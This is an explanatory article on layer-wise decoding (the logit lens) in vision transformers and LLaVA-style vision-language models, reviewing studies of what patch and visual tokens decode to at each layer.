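# Layer-wise decoding in vision transformers and vision-language models

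## What does it mean to decode an intermediate layer of an image model?

Layer-wise decoding is a way to inspect a neural network partway through its computation. Image and language transformers pass their input through a stack of layers, often a few dozen. Normally, only the last layer's output reaches the matrix that produces an answer, such as the class "zebra" or the next word of a sentence. To decode an intermediate layer, a researcher applies that same matrix to the internal state at, say, layer 10 of 32 and reads off the highest-scoring label or word. The method is appealing largely because it needs no extra training.

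The technique began with text models. *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space* (Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig, 2023) applied it to image classifiers. A year later, two groups independently tried it on vision-language models, which take an image and a text prompt and answer in text. Their papers were *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) and *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations* (Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues, 2024). Researchers have since used such readouts to locate objects in images and to detect descriptions of objects that are not there. Some have also used them to flag jailbreak attempts, which are inputs designed to get around a model's safety training.

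### From patches to class scores

Researchers first designed the transformer for sequences of words, so using one on an image means turning the image into a sequence. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) did this by cutting the image into square patches of equal size. An image of H by W pixels, with patches P pixels on a side, yields N = HW/P² patches, so a 224 by 224 image with a patch size of 16 yields 196. Each colour patch contains 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. A learned linear projection maps those numbers to a vector of fixed length, and the model then adds a position embedding, a learned vector that marks the patch's place in the sequence.

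From this point on the network holds one vector per position and keeps revising it. The vector for one position after a given layer is its hidden state, and a position that started as a patch is a patch token. Each layer makes two revisions. Self-attention computes a weighted mix of information from the positions in the sequence, and a small feed-forward network (an MLP) then works on each position separately. Neither overwrites the vector. Both add to it, so that for any position

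h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l),

where a(l) is the attention output at layer l and f(l) the MLP output. This running sum is what makes early decoding possible at all: the hidden state has the same length at every layer, so a matrix that fits the last one fits all of them. Whether the result means anything is a separate matter, which only experiments can settle.

To classify the image, the model needs one vector for the whole picture. Dosovitskiy and colleagues put an extra position at the front of the sequence, the class token, which starts from a learned vector and not from any patch. Attention moves information from the patches into it, layer by layer. After the last layer the model normalises the class token's vector and multiplies it by the class embedding matrix E, which has one row per class. Each row gives one dot product, and so one score, or logit. The softmax function exponentiates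 the logits and divides by their sum, which turns them into probabilities:

p = softmax(E · x_cls).

Vilas and colleagues treat each row of E as a prototype of its class, a pattern that raises the class's score when it is present in the vector. The final classification step uses only the class token, which has already received information from the patch tokens through attention. Layer-wise decoding multiplies E by the hidden state of a patch token, at the last layer or any earlier one.

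### From patches to sentences

A classifier can only choose from a fixed list, so a model that answers in sentences needs a language model after the image encoder. Much of the decoding research has used LLaVA, a family of models built this way. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built the first LLaVA by joining two existing networks with a small new one, the connector. The image encoder is the vision transformer from CLIP, which OpenAI trained to give similar vectors to images and their matching captions, and the language model is Vicuna. The connector maps the encoder's output into the language model's input space. It was a single linear layer in the first LLaVA. For LLaVA-1.5, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, replaced it with a two-layer MLP and raised the image resolution to 336 by 336 pixels.

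LLaVA-1.5's encoder divides a 336-by-336-pixel image into patches 14 pixels wide, which gives a 24-by-24 grid of 576 patches. The encoder runs these through its transformer layers, and the connector converts the 576 resulting vectors into 576 visual tokens, each as long as the vector the language model uses for a word. The visual tokens join the words of the prompt in the input sequence, and the language model processes the whole sequence with no separate pathway for images. In the version with 7 billion parameters, the encoder has 24 layers and the language model has 32, according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026). Neo and colleagues report that the language model contains more than 95% of the system's parameters, and give this as a reason to search there for how the system handles what is in the picture.

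LLaVA's connector processes each patch vector separately, so the hundredth visual token still corresponds to the hundredth patch, and researchers can map what they decode from a token back to its place in the image. InstructBLIP's connector instead condenses the patches into a smaller set of vectors that have no fixed place on the grid. Jiang and colleagues studied both models but used only LLaVA to locate objects in the image.

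The language model's counterpart of the class embedding matrix is the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row for each vocabulary entry. The vocabulary includes whole words, word fragments and punctuation. Normally, the model multiplies W_U by the final layer's hidden state at the last position and uses the result to compute a probability for each possible next token.

### The logit lens

Applying W_U to the hidden state h of an intermediate layer gives the logit lens:

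p = softmax(W_U h).

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in August 2020 in the post *interpreting GPT*, which grew out of work with GPT-2, an early text model from OpenAI. The blogger observed that applying the last layer's readout function to earlier layers already yields word distributions that make intuitive sense.

In an invented example, hidden states have three coordinates and the vocabulary has three entries. A visual token has the hidden state (0, 1, 1) at one layer, and the next layer adds (2, −1, 0), giving h = (2, 0, 1).

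| Vocabulary entry | Row of W_U | Logit for (0, 1, 1) | Probability | Logit for (2, 0, 1) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 0.21 | 3 | 0.71 |
| grass | (0, 2, 0) | 2 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.04 |
| comma | (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 0.21 | 2 | 0.26 |

Each logit is a dot product. For "cat" at the later layer, it is 2×1 + 0×0 + 1×1 = 3. The readout changes from "grass" to "cat" within one layer. Real experiments use vectors with thousands of coordinates and a full vocabulary, and they decode every visual token at every layer. For one image in LLaVA-1.5, 576 visual tokens and 32 layers give 576 × 32 = 18,432 readouts.

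The softmax ranks some vocabulary entry first even when a hidden state has nothing to do with any word. With 18,432 hidden states decoded per image, a few of the top-ranked words will seem to fit their patches by chance. A handful of well-chosen patches that decode to the right word is therefore weak evidence. Better evidence is how often the decoded words match their patches across many images, compared with a baseline.

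The formula above also leaves something out. A transformer does not feed the raw hidden state to its output matrix. It first applies a final normalisation, which brings the vector to a standard scale; Dosovitskiy and colleagues place this step between the last layer and the classification head, and language models such as Vicuna have it in the corresponding place. A lens that reproduces what the model would output if it stopped at an intermediate layer should include it:

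p = softmax(W_U · norm(h)).

Published formulas often omit the step. Jiang and colleagues write the logits simply as W_U · h, and so do Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, a study of why vision-language models give wrong answers. That may be no more than shorthand, but the difference is real. Double the toy vector to (4, 0, 2) and the logits become 6, 0 and 4. The order has not changed, yet the probability of "cat" has gone from 0.71 to 0.88. Neo and colleagues note that visual tokens typically have much larger norms than text tokens, so a lens without normalisation could report high confidence for no better reason than vector length. Methods that use only the ranking of words escape this particular problem, whereas methods that use the probabilities do not. (Real normalisation layers also multiply each coordinate by a learned weight, which can change the ranking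 too.)

### Why images were an unlikely case

The logit lens has a straightforward rationale in text models. The model is trained to predict the next word at every position, and every layer adds to the same running sum, so it is not very surprising if the sum starts to point toward the correct word's row of W_U some layers before the end. Neo and colleagues give this explanation but note that it does not cover visual tokens.

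This is because Liu and colleagues computed LLaVA's training loss only on the words of the answer, so no visual token ever had a target word of its own. They first trained the connector on 595,000 image-caption pairs with everything else frozen, then trained the connector and the language model together on 158,000 instruction examples for the chatbot version. In both stages, training changed the visual tokens only through their effect on the model's predictions of the answer, which comes later in the sequence. A vector can improve those predictions without resembling any row of the unembedding matrix.

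In text, training pushes the final hidden state at each word toward the next word, so in the phrase "black cat" the state at "black" moves toward "cat". The nearest equivalent for a patch showing a cat's ear would be a prediction of the next patch, but no vocabulary entry stands for that. So if a visual token over the ear decodes to "cat", the word describes the token's own contents, whereas the unembedding matrix is trained on text to predict what comes next.

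Patches also differ from words in a simpler way. A patch 14 pixels wide may contain some fur and a strip of sofa, or only plain sky. The overview *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes LLaVA's input as a short sequence of "visual words", which is fair as a description of the format, since the vectors have the same dimension as text embeddings and appear in the same sequence. But the connector can output any vector, not just ones that match words. Neo and colleagues relied on earlier work for the claim that decoding these vectors directly through the vocabulary gives meaningless results.

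The same doubt applied to image classifiers, a simpler case. Vilas and colleagues point out that training multiplies only the last block's class token by the class embedding matrix. Nothing in training requires patch tokens to align with the class prototypes at any layer, and whether they do was an open question when the researchers began their study.

There were some reasons to expect decoding to work. Visual tokens pass through the same layers and weights as words, and Liu and colleagues intended LLaVA's first training stage to align image features with the language model's word embeddings. Decoding partly worked for both classifiers and LLaVA, and Neo and colleagues wrote that they were surprised.

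A failed readout is harder to interpret than a successful one. If a visual token decodes to gibberish, the information may be missing, or it may be present in a form that the unembedding matrix W_U does not map to sensible tokens. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens does not yield plausible predictions even for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, which are text models, so the usual rationale for the lens fully applies to them.

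### What the question cannot change

In a LLaVA-style model, every position in the image encoder can attend to every other, while a causal mask in the language model restricts each position to itself and the positions before it. The language model adds a mask value M to the attention score between position i and position j before the softmax, with M = 0 when j is at or before i and M = −∞ when j comes later. The softmax turns −∞ into a weight of exactly zero. Language models need the mask because they learn to predict the next word, and without it they would have access to that word during training.

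The image usually comes before the question in the prompt, so the visual tokens cannot attend to the question at any layer. Veikherman and colleagues point out that the visual tokens' vocabulary rankings therefore depend only on the image. For a given picture, these tokens have the same hidden states and decode to the same words whether a user asks for the colour of the car or the number of dogs. Researchers need only one pass per image, and a leading question cannot affect the decoded words. However, the readout cannot show which details the model selects for a particular question, because any such selection has to happen later, at the text positions.

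The readout is independent of the question only when the image comes first. LLaVA's prompts open with a system message, which visual tokens can attend to because it precedes the image, but this message stays the same from question to question, so it doesn't make the readout depend on the question. Liu and colleagues trained the first LLaVA with the image placed at random before or after the first question, so the model can take either order. When the question comes first, the readout may well vary with it.

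The mask also applies among the visual tokens. They enter the language model as a flat sequence, row by row, so a token from the top left corner cannot use information from the bottom right while the language model runs. This restriction matters less because the encoder has already mixed information across the whole image in both directions. As a result, a visual token never represents only its own patch, and it may already carry information about objects elsewhere in the image when it reaches the language model.

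## Do image patches inside a classifier carry the class before the last layer?

In most of the vision transformers tested, image patches do carry the class before the last layer. Through the layers, the correct class rises in the ranking at individual patches, first over the object and later over the background too. By the last layer of a standard model, it ranks first at more than half of all patch tokens. Vilas and colleagues showed this in 2023 with seven classifiers. A much wider comparison in 2026 found a similar pattern in models of the same kind, but also found accurate classifiers in which the background scores higher than the object.

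### The score and the rate

Vilas and colleagues took five random validation images per class from ImageNet-S, a subset of ImageNet with outlines of the objects. They decoded every patch token after every layer and ranked the classes by their logits.

To turn a ranking into a number, they defined class identifiability. If k classes out of C score higher than the correct one, then

class identifiability = 1 − k/C.

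Suppose a patch token ranks the correct class 51st among the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Fifty classes rank higher, so the token's class identifiability is 1 − 50/1,000 = 0.95. A token that ranks the correct class first has an identifiability of 1, and random rankings average about 0.5.

The main results use a stricter measure, the class identifiability rate, which is the share of patch tokens with a score of exactly 1. If the correct class ranked 51st for every patch token in an image, the mean score would be 0.95 but the rate would be zero. Random guessing among 1,000 classes gives a rate of 0.1%.

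| Model | What sets it apart | Last-layer patch tokens that rank the correct class first | Images with at least one such token | Accuracy of the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 12 layers, 32-pixel patches | 60.73% | 95.58% | 81.71% |
| ViT-B/16 | 12 layers, 16-pixel patches | 67.04% | 97.45% | 85.69% |
| ViT-L/16 | 24 layers, 16-pixel patches | 72.58% | 97.12% | 86.00% |
| MIIL | pre-training on higher-quality labels | 78.52% | 95.52% | 86.26% |
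| Refinement | extra module that aligns all tokens with the classes | 79.64% | 96.26% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR100 | fine-tuning on a set with 100 classes | 90.35% | – | – |
| GAP | average of the patch tokens in place of a class token | 52.09% | 98.53% | 84.13% |

All seven rates are far above chance, but they are not all comparable. The CIFAR100 model has only 100 classes, so guessing would be right 1% of the time, and the Refinement model has a component built to produce the alignment in question.

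Oddly, the lowest rate belongs to the one standard-style model whose training did send patch tokens through the class embedding matrix. Global average pooling (GAP) replaces the class token with the mean of the N patch tokens. If that mean goes straight into the matrix, then

E · (1/N) Σ xᵢ = (1/N) Σ (E · xᵢ),

so the logits for the image are the average of the logits for its patches. The training loss depends only on this average. A few patches with very strong logits for the right class can be enough, whatever the others decode to. That would fit the GAP row, which has the smallest share of correct patches and the largest share of images with at least one.

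In models with a class token, the last layer's patch tokens have no effect on the training loss, because nothing later in the network uses them. This makes the last layer a slightly strange place to measure, so Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026) decode the layer before it in these models in *The Explainability Illusion*, the wide comparison mentioned above. They also checked the last layer and found that it follows the same pattern as the rest of the model, so the 2023 rates are probably not an accident of the layer chosen.

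The table also shows that, in every model with both figures, more images contain a patch that ranks the correct class first than are classified correctly. For ViT-B/32, the gap implies that almost 14% of images, at a minimum, had such a patch but were misclassified. Vilas and colleagues conclude that misclassified images often hold information about the correct class.

*Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (Karjauv, 2026) found the same on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that standard classifiers tend to misclassify. MaxViT, an image model that combines attention with average pooling, classified 23.3% of them correctly, but the correct class ranked first in at least one cell of its patch grid for 56.9%. Part of that gap arises because the grid gets many guesses per image, while the final answer gets one. With five guesses for the whole image, MaxViT reached 49.2%, closing most of the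 gap. EfficientNet, a convolutional network, classified 3.8% correctly with one guess and 16.6% with five, still well below the 30.6% for which at least one cell ranked the correct class first.

### Object patches first, background patches later

Vilas and colleagues found that mean class identifiability rose with depth in all seven models for both patch and class tokens, but patch tokens varied more. Using the object outlines in ImageNet-S, they traced some of this variation to whether a token lay over the object or the background. Object tokens reached high scores earlier than background tokens and scored higher, though the difference shrank in the deeper layers. At the end of ViT-B/32, the correct class ranked first for 71.91% of object tokens and 56.24% of background tokens.

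Joseph and Nanda (March 2024) published a visual version of the same readout in *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems*, on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. They fed every patch token to the classification head of an ImageNet model, drew the winning class as an emoji on the patch, and reported that the readouts act as a rough segmentation map. In a photo of a cat sitting in a toilet, the cat's patches were labelled "cat" and the toilet's patches "toilet", although the model was trained to predict only one class per image. When they decoded the same photo layer by layer, the animal first appeared as a dog, just before block 9, and became a cat one block later.

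The post also shows errors in such maps. The centre of a green apple decoded to "bagel", and a picture of children decoded to "abaya", which Joseph and Nanda attribute partly to the model's 1,000-class vocabulary. The post covers only a handful of pictures and gives no error rate, so its examples are best taken as illustrations. They do show that different patches in one picture can decode to different objects, each in its own place. The class identifiability rate cannot show this because it tracks only one correct class per image.

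Other researchers apply the lens only to the class token, because it is the only token multiplied by the class embedding matrix in training. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) uses this method to find the layer at which the correct class first ranks highest. *Looking Beyond The Top-1* (2024) applies it to ViT-L/16 on 5,000 images and reports that the model's final first choice tends to settle at an earlier layer than its second, and its second earlier than its third. The agreement with a strict order was moderate but statistically significant. Using only the class token gives a cleaner measure of when the model's own answer forms, but it doesn't provide a map of class information across the image patches.

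### Cutting patches off from one another

A patch token might come to decode as "zebra" from the stripes in its own 32-pixel square alone, from information in neighbouring patches, or from class information already present in the class token. Vilas and colleagues tested these possibilities on ViT-B/32 by disabling parts of the network.

First they set every attention weight between different patch tokens to zero, so that no patch could receive information from another. The class identifiability rate fell from 60.73% to 0.12%, which is about chance level. This intervention is drastic, because the network never ran in that state during training and may break down for more than one reason. Still, the result shows that patches in this model do not come to carry the class from their own pixels alone. Next they cut only the attention from patch tokens to the class token. The rate did not change,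 so the patches are not copying the class from that token.

In another test, they deleted some patches from the input after the model had added position embeddings. Deleting the background patches lowered the rate for object tokens from 71.91% to 44.70%, and deleting the object patches lowered the rate for background tokens from 56.24% to 38.68%, so each group evidently depends on the other.

The 38.68% is more surprising, because the correct class ranks first for these tokens even though the object is missing from the image. Vilas and colleagues infer that the class prototypes include typical surroundings, so that savanna grass alone can count towards "zebra". That is plausible, but slivers of the object in patches along its outline may also contribute. So may the shape of the gap left by the removed tokens, which the network could in principle infer from the position embeddings of the remaining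 ones.

Karjauv ran a similar test on more recent architectures and covered the object's bounding box, which hides the animal's outline. In the attention-based models MaxViT and Swin, at least one background cell decoded to the correct class in about 90% of intact images. With the object covered, the figures fell to 37.9% and 35.8%. In three convolutional networks, where information spreads more locally, the figure was only 34.5% to 55.3% for intact images and fell less when the object was covered. So in attention-based models, much of the class information in the background seems to come from the object, and a smaller part from the scene. A patch of grass that decodes to "zebra" is therefore not evidence that the patch contains any zebra.

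### What attention and the MLPs add

The same projection also works on the separate updates that attention and the MLP make in each layer. Vilas and colleagues multiplied the class embedding matrix by the output of each component and counted how often the correct class's logit was higher there than in the component's input. Attention did this more often than chance at some stage in every model. The MLPs mostly did it less often than chance, apart from a sharp peak around the second-to-last layer. (The GAP model was an exception to the late peak.)

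The weights show a similar pattern. An MLP's output is a weighted sum of learned vectors, and multiplying those vectors by the class embedding matrix also gives class logits. One vector in layer 11 of ViT-B/32 has its highest logits for racket, tennis ball, ping-pong ball, volleyball and croquet ball; another has its highest for five breeds of dog. MLP vectors match individual classes more closely than attention vectors do. Vilas and colleagues conclude that attention makes weak updates to many tokens, starting early, while the late MLPs make strong updates to fewer tokens. In most of the models, the active late MLP vectors pointed to the correct class more often in images the model classified correctly, which suggests that these updates affect the answer.

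### Does a trained probe do better?

The usual alternative to this method is a linear probe, a small classifier trained on one layer's hidden states to predict the class. A probe can find information in any direction of the hidden state, including directions that the rest of the network ignores, whereas the class embedding matrix only picks up information in the form that the model uses for its final answer.

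Vilas and colleagues trained a separate probe for every token position and layer of ViT-B/32, using ten examples per class. In some inner layers, the probes predicted the correct class more often than the class embedding matrix did, so the probes detect more sensitively what information is present.

The second comparison tested whether each method gives high scores to the patches that matter to the model's decision. If it does, deleting the highest-scoring patches first should reduce accuracy quickly, and deleting the lowest-scoring ones first should do little harm. The probes' scores did not significantly predict which patches the decision depended on, but the scores from the class embedding matrix did. Using the matrix's scores, Vilas and colleagues could delete up to 60% of the patches, lowest-scoring first, without losing accuracy.

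The comparison is uneven because it measured patch importance differently for the two methods. For the probes, a patch's importance was how well the probe could read the class from it. For the class embedding matrix, the researchers decoded the class token at each layer, computed the error for the correct class, and measured how fast that error would shrink as the class token's attention to a given patch increased. This measure is a gradient tied directly to the decision. It performed about as well as an established gradient-based method, slightly behind it on both deletion tests. A fairer comparison would have tested the probes against the plain class identifiability of each patch. The experiment supports the general warning that a model may not use information that can be read from it, but it leaves open whether a direct patch readout would have done better than the probes.

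### Accurate classifiers with an inverted map

These results all come from seven models, most of them closely related. Schaffer and colleagues tested 25 vision transformer classifiers with a different measure. They took the correct class's logit at every patch, averaged it separately over the object patches and the background patches, and counted the images in which the object had the higher average. They call a model aligned if this holds for at least two thirds of the images, and inverted if it holds for less than one third.

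Nineteen of the 25 models were aligned, and 17 of those scored above 90%. The models most similar to the ones from 2023 scored 97.5% (ViT-B/32), 98.4% (ViT-B/16) and 97.8% (ViT-L/16). In ViT-B/16, the early layers showed no clear difference between object and background, but the difference grew with depth, much as in the earlier work.

Four models were inverted. Two were trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for solutions that stay good under small changes to the weights. The other two were the smaller versions of DeiT, a family of vision transformers designed to learn from less data. In DeiT-S, the object outscored the background in only 1.4% of images, although the model classified 90.6% of the same dataset correctly. In the larger DeiT-B, the object outscored the background in 92.2% of images. High accuracy therefore does not rule out inversion. The inversion remained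 when Schaffer and colleagues measured only direction, so the length of the hidden states was not the cause.

The other two models, both large versions of DINOv2, fell in between. In the one without register tokens, the second-to-last layer gave inverted results for images of animals and no clear pattern for other images.

An inverted map does not mean that the patches lack the class. *Superpixel Tokenization for Vision Transformers* (2024) repeated the class identifiability analysis on DeiT and found that, in the deeper layers, its patch tokens did almost as well as its class token. Both results can hold at once. Class identifiability compares classes within a single patch, whereas the alignment measure compares patches for a single class, and "zebra" can come first everywhere while its logit is highest over the grass. (The same paper found lower rates for the patch tokens of SuiT, a model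 that divides the image into irregular regions of similar pixels instead of squares.)

Schaffer and colleagues explain how a good classifier can end up with an inverted map, using a proof about a very small transformer. To illustrate the core of the proof with invented numbers, suppose three patches hold 5, 1 and 1 units of evidence for a class, with the object in the first. Attention adds up the evidence, multiplies the sum by a constant α, and adds the result to every token. The classification head divides by α to undo the scaling. The class token starts at zero, so it decodes to 7α/α = 7, whatever α is. A patch token with evidence e also keeps its own value, so it decodes to (e + 7α)/α = 7 + e/α.

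| α | Class token | Object patch | Background patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 12 | 8 |
| −1 | 7 | 2 | 6 |
| 100 | 7 | 7.05 | 7.01 |

All three networks give the same output for every image, so their training loss is identical. Yet the first has an aligned map, the second an inverted one, and the third almost no map. The full proof gives the same three outcomes for the best possible classifier on a simple task.

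The toy network shows what is possible but does not explain why DeiT-S and DeiT-B differ. To look for causes, Schaffer and colleagues trained several hundred small vision transformers on artificial images, each with a signal placed on a noisy background. The strength of the signal relative to the noise had the largest effect, but even with the same task and data, different random seeds could lead to different maps, so anyone who wants to use patch readouts on a new classifier has to check that classifier first.

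### Text in place of a class list

CLIP's image encoder, the type used inside LLaVA, ends in a projection P into a space it shares with a text encoder. To classify a picture, a user encodes phrases such as "a photo of a zebra" and picks the one whose vector is closest in direction to the image's, as measured by cosine similarity. The encoded phrases replace the rows of the class embedding matrix E, which CLIP lacks, and a researcher can add new phrases at will.

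Projecting each patch token into the shared space and comparing it with the phrases works badly. Schaffer and colleagues found that all 26 CLIP-type models they tested were inverted, with the object scoring higher than the background in only 1.5% to 22.5% of images (4.3% for OpenAI's CLIP-L/14). CLIP's loss function does not seem to be the cause, because a model they trained with SigLIP's loss was also inverted.

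Two groups had already found less direct routes in 2023. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, decode what each patch contributes to the class token, not the patch token itself. Since every layer adds to a running sum, the final image vector splits into pieces, one for each patch i, attention head h and layer l:

c(i, h, l) = P · a · W · zᵢ,

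where zᵢ is the patch's hidden state going into the layer, a the attention weight that the class token gives it, and W the head's own matrix. (The formula leaves out normalisation, which they handle separately.) Each piece lies in the shared space, so it has a similarity to any phrase. Adding up the pieces for one patch gives its total contribution, and maps of these contributions pick out objects well enough to serve as segmentations.

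The toy network suggests why this can succeed where direct projection fails. With α = −1, the patches contribute −5, −1 and −1 to the class token, and the head turns these into 5, 1 and 1. The decoded contributions rank the patches correctly, even though decoding the patch tokens directly ranks them incorrectly. This is only an analogy, but it fits both sets of results.

Gandelsman and colleagues found that the direct contributions come very late in the network. When they replaced the contributions of all attention layers except the last four with their averages over many images, accuracy barely changed. Doing the same to all the MLPs in ViT-L/14 lowered accuracy only from 75.25% to 74.12%. They also found attention heads that specialise in properties such as colours, shapes or counting, though many heads had no clear role. The earlier layers may still matter, because the method leaves out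 whatever they pass on to later layers. *Decoding Vision Transformers* (2025) gives a hint of what the earlier layers do. It fed hidden states from a 48-layer CLIP encoder to an image generator, and the generated pictures began to resemble the input at around layer 30, although the test used only eight images.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting and Controlling Vision Foundation Models via Text Explanations*, also decode patch tokens, but first pass them through the remaining layers. From the chosen layer onwards, they turn off attention between tokens and keep only the steps that process each token separately. They assume that a token that no longer attends to others keeps its meaning while the remaining layers translate it into the final format. This is compatible with the collapse to 0.12% in ViT-B/32, because those patches could not exchange information from the start,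 whereas these have already done so in the earlier layers.

To check the resulting labels, Chen and colleagues masked the object that a token's label named and measured how far the label fell in the ranking. It fell 40% to 120% further than with random masks of the same total area. They also used the labels to change the model's output. In satellite images that CLIP had classified as highways, they replaced the tokens labelled as cars with tokens labelled as planes from airport images. CLIP then classified 73% of the images as airports, compared with 18% when they replaced the same number of random tokens. They also printed the word "ocean" on 100 pictures of forests, and CLIP recognised only 1% of them as forest. Blanking the tokens that decoded to phrases like "text" or "word" raised this to 98%, compared with 17% for blanking random tokens.

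These tests cover one model, CLIP-B/32, and the satellite experiments use few images and classes. Adding a little random noise at each layer raised the highway result from 73% to 95%, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the unfamiliar state a network enters without attention. But the replacements changed the model's answer in the direction the labels predicted, which is stronger evidence than a map that merely looks right.

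## What do visual tokens decode to inside LLaVA, and at which depth?

In LLaVA-1.5, about a quarter of the visual tokens on a large object decode to the object's name, and the match is best roughly three quarters of the way through the language model. Neo and colleagues measured this in October 2024 by applying the logit lens to the visual tokens at every layer and keeping only the top-ranked vocabulary entry for each. They used 170 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes in which annotators outlined the objects and assigned each to one of 80 classes. The chosen objects were about half as wide as the image and a third as high.

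At the best layer for each image, an average of 23.7% of the tokens on the object decoded to its class name. For an object covering about 12 by 8 patches, or 96 visual tokens, that is around 23 tokens. The share was close to zero in the early layers, and the best layer was on average number 25.7 of 33. The language model has 32 layers, so the count of 33 presumably includes the input to the first one.

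### How to read the 23.7%

Choosing the best layer separately for each image inflates the average match rate. Suppose that 30% of the object's tokens match at layer 22 and 10% at layer 28 in one image, and the reverse is true in another. Averaging each image's best layer gives 30%, but using either layer for both images gives 20%, which is what someone who had to choose a layer in advance would get.

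The scoring rule biases the result in the opposite direction, because it counts only the exact class name as correct. COCO has a class for people but none for sweaters, so a token on someone's chest that decodes to the start of "sweater" is a miss, even though "sweater" describes the patch better than "person". Synonyms, parts of objects and words in other languages are misses too. The published numbers don't show which of the two biases is larger, so 23.7% is best treated as a rough estimate.

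The object's name still comes up on the object's own tokens far more often than chance, since a random pick from the language model's vocabulary of about 32,000 entries would almost never be right. A more demanding baseline would be how often the name comes up on tokens away from the object, but Neo and colleagues do not report this. Their separate ablation experiments suggest that most of the information about an object is in the tokens at its location.

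Some of the remaining tokens decode to words with no visual content. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) reports that at layers 26 to 28, close to where Neo and colleagues found the best match, image patches often decode to punctuation, articles and prepositions. After the researchers removed a component they attribute to a general bias towards text, the patches decoded to words such as "bench" and "refrigerator". A visual token can therefore carry an object's name even when another word ranks first.

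What the lens decodes also depends on the quality of the visual tokens. Hu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Clearly, Reasoning Confidently*, trained a small add-on module that mixes information about object classes into LLaVA-1.5's visual tokens. In a driving scene, the modified tokens on a bus decoded to more meaningful words than the original ones, with higher confidence. This is one example, and the module was designed to make tokens more specific to their class. But the language model was unchanged, so at least in this case its input limited what the lens could decode.

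### Parts, patterns and foreign words

Individual readouts are often more specific than a class name. In one photograph, tokens on a sweater decoded to "swe", "diam" and "cross", which Neo and colleagues read as the garment and its diamond and cross pattern. In a picture of a child in a go-kart, tokens on the face decoded to "look" and "gaz", presumably the start of "gaze", rather than "face". The researchers completed the word fragments with what they call an educated guess, and they picked these examples from a range of middle and late layers. The examples don't show how often the lens returns such specific readouts.

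In a picture of a switch, some visual tokens decoded to the words for "year" and "month" in Chinese and Korean. Neo and colleagues found this somewhat surprising because earlier work had shown that the intermediate layers of Llama models tend to decode to English when processing text in other languages. LLaVA's language model, Vicuna, derives from Llama. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) reports the same tendency in Llama-3. On 1,000 Chinese passages from Wikipedia, the hidden states from layer 17 to layer 31 were closer to the English translation of the next word than to the Chinese word itself. It is still unclear why some visual tokens decode to Chinese or Korean instead.

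In the strangest example, a picture of a bunch of apples, background tokens decoded to number words, possibly a count of the apples. Neo and colleagues replaced those tokens with an average token before they entered the language model. The model's description of the image stayed the same, and those positions still decoded to numbers. Since the replaced tokens held nothing specific to this image, the numbers must have come either from other positions through attention or from the language model's own processing. Neo and colleagues suspect the latter and call the numbers a possible artifact.

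### Colour, material and shape

*LatentLens* (2026) notes that a single visual token might represent several objects and different attributes. The top-ranked entry can show only one of them, so for a token on a yellow car it can be "yellow" or "car", but not both. Counting correct object names therefore doesn't show at which depth attributes become readable.

In October 2026, Veikherman and colleagues examined which words visual tokens decode to at each layer of LLaVA-1.6-7B, a later version that uses Mistral-7B instead of Vicuna as its language model. They used photographs from Visual Attributes in the Wild, a dataset in which annotators marked each object's location and listed its attributes. For three objects, they sampled five visual tokens from inside the marked region and printed the top-ranked word at every layer. For a plate, the early layers gave nothing useful, and "plate", "white"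 and "round" appeared only from the middle layers onward. For a hat and a bowl, the object names already ranked first in the earliest layers, and the attributes "red" and "glass" appeared later.

So even within one model, an object's name can appear with its attributes or well before them. The early appearance of "hat" and "bowl" also differs from what Neo and colleagues found in LLaVA-1.5, where early layers gave almost no matches. The different language model may be responsible, or these two objects may be unusual, but fifteen tokens are too few to tell.

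For a larger test on about 6,000 images, Veikherman and colleagues replaced the top-ranked word with a comparison between words. To check for yellow, they find the position of "yellow" in the token's vocabulary ranking and compute

score = rival words ranked below "yellow" ÷ all rival words,

where the rivals are the other colours. They average this over the tokens inside the object's region. If "yellow" ranks 400th in the vocabulary and every other colour ranks lower still, the score is 1. Neo and colleagues' method would have found no trace of yellow in the same token.

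The scores from all layers then go into a small trained classifier. AUROC measures its accuracy as the probability that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance.

| What the classifier looks for | Words the target has to outrank | AUROC in LLaVA-1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 10 other colours | 0.97 |
| Material | 14 other materials | 0.97 |
| Shape | 4 other shapes | 0.91 |
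| Object name | the rest of the vocabulary | 0.90 |

The last row isn't comparable with the others, so the table doesn't show that colours are easier to read than objects. An object's name competes with the whole vocabulary, and the classifier must distinguish the object's region from the rest of the image. For attributes, the task is to distinguish the values that annotators marked as present from those they marked as absent.

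To find the depth, Veikherman and colleagues trained a separate classifier on each layer's score. The evidence generally grew stronger towards the upper layers, but the pattern varied. In LLaVA-1.6, the evidence for object names rose gradually. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-7B, material was already readable in the early layers, whereas colour and object names rose sharply near the end. The researchers conclude that visual evidence does not become accessible at any single layer.

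Shape was the hardest attribute in both models. Veikherman and colleagues suggest that a small piece of a red wooden table is enough to show its colour and grain, but someone has to see the edge to know whether the table is round. Their development data fit this explanation. When they used only the highest-scoring token in a region of LLaVA-1.6's input, with one classifier for all shapes, the AUROC for shape was 0.53, barely above chance. Averaging over the whole region raised it to 0.84. For colour, the highest-scoring token alone gave 0.75, and the average gave 0.95.

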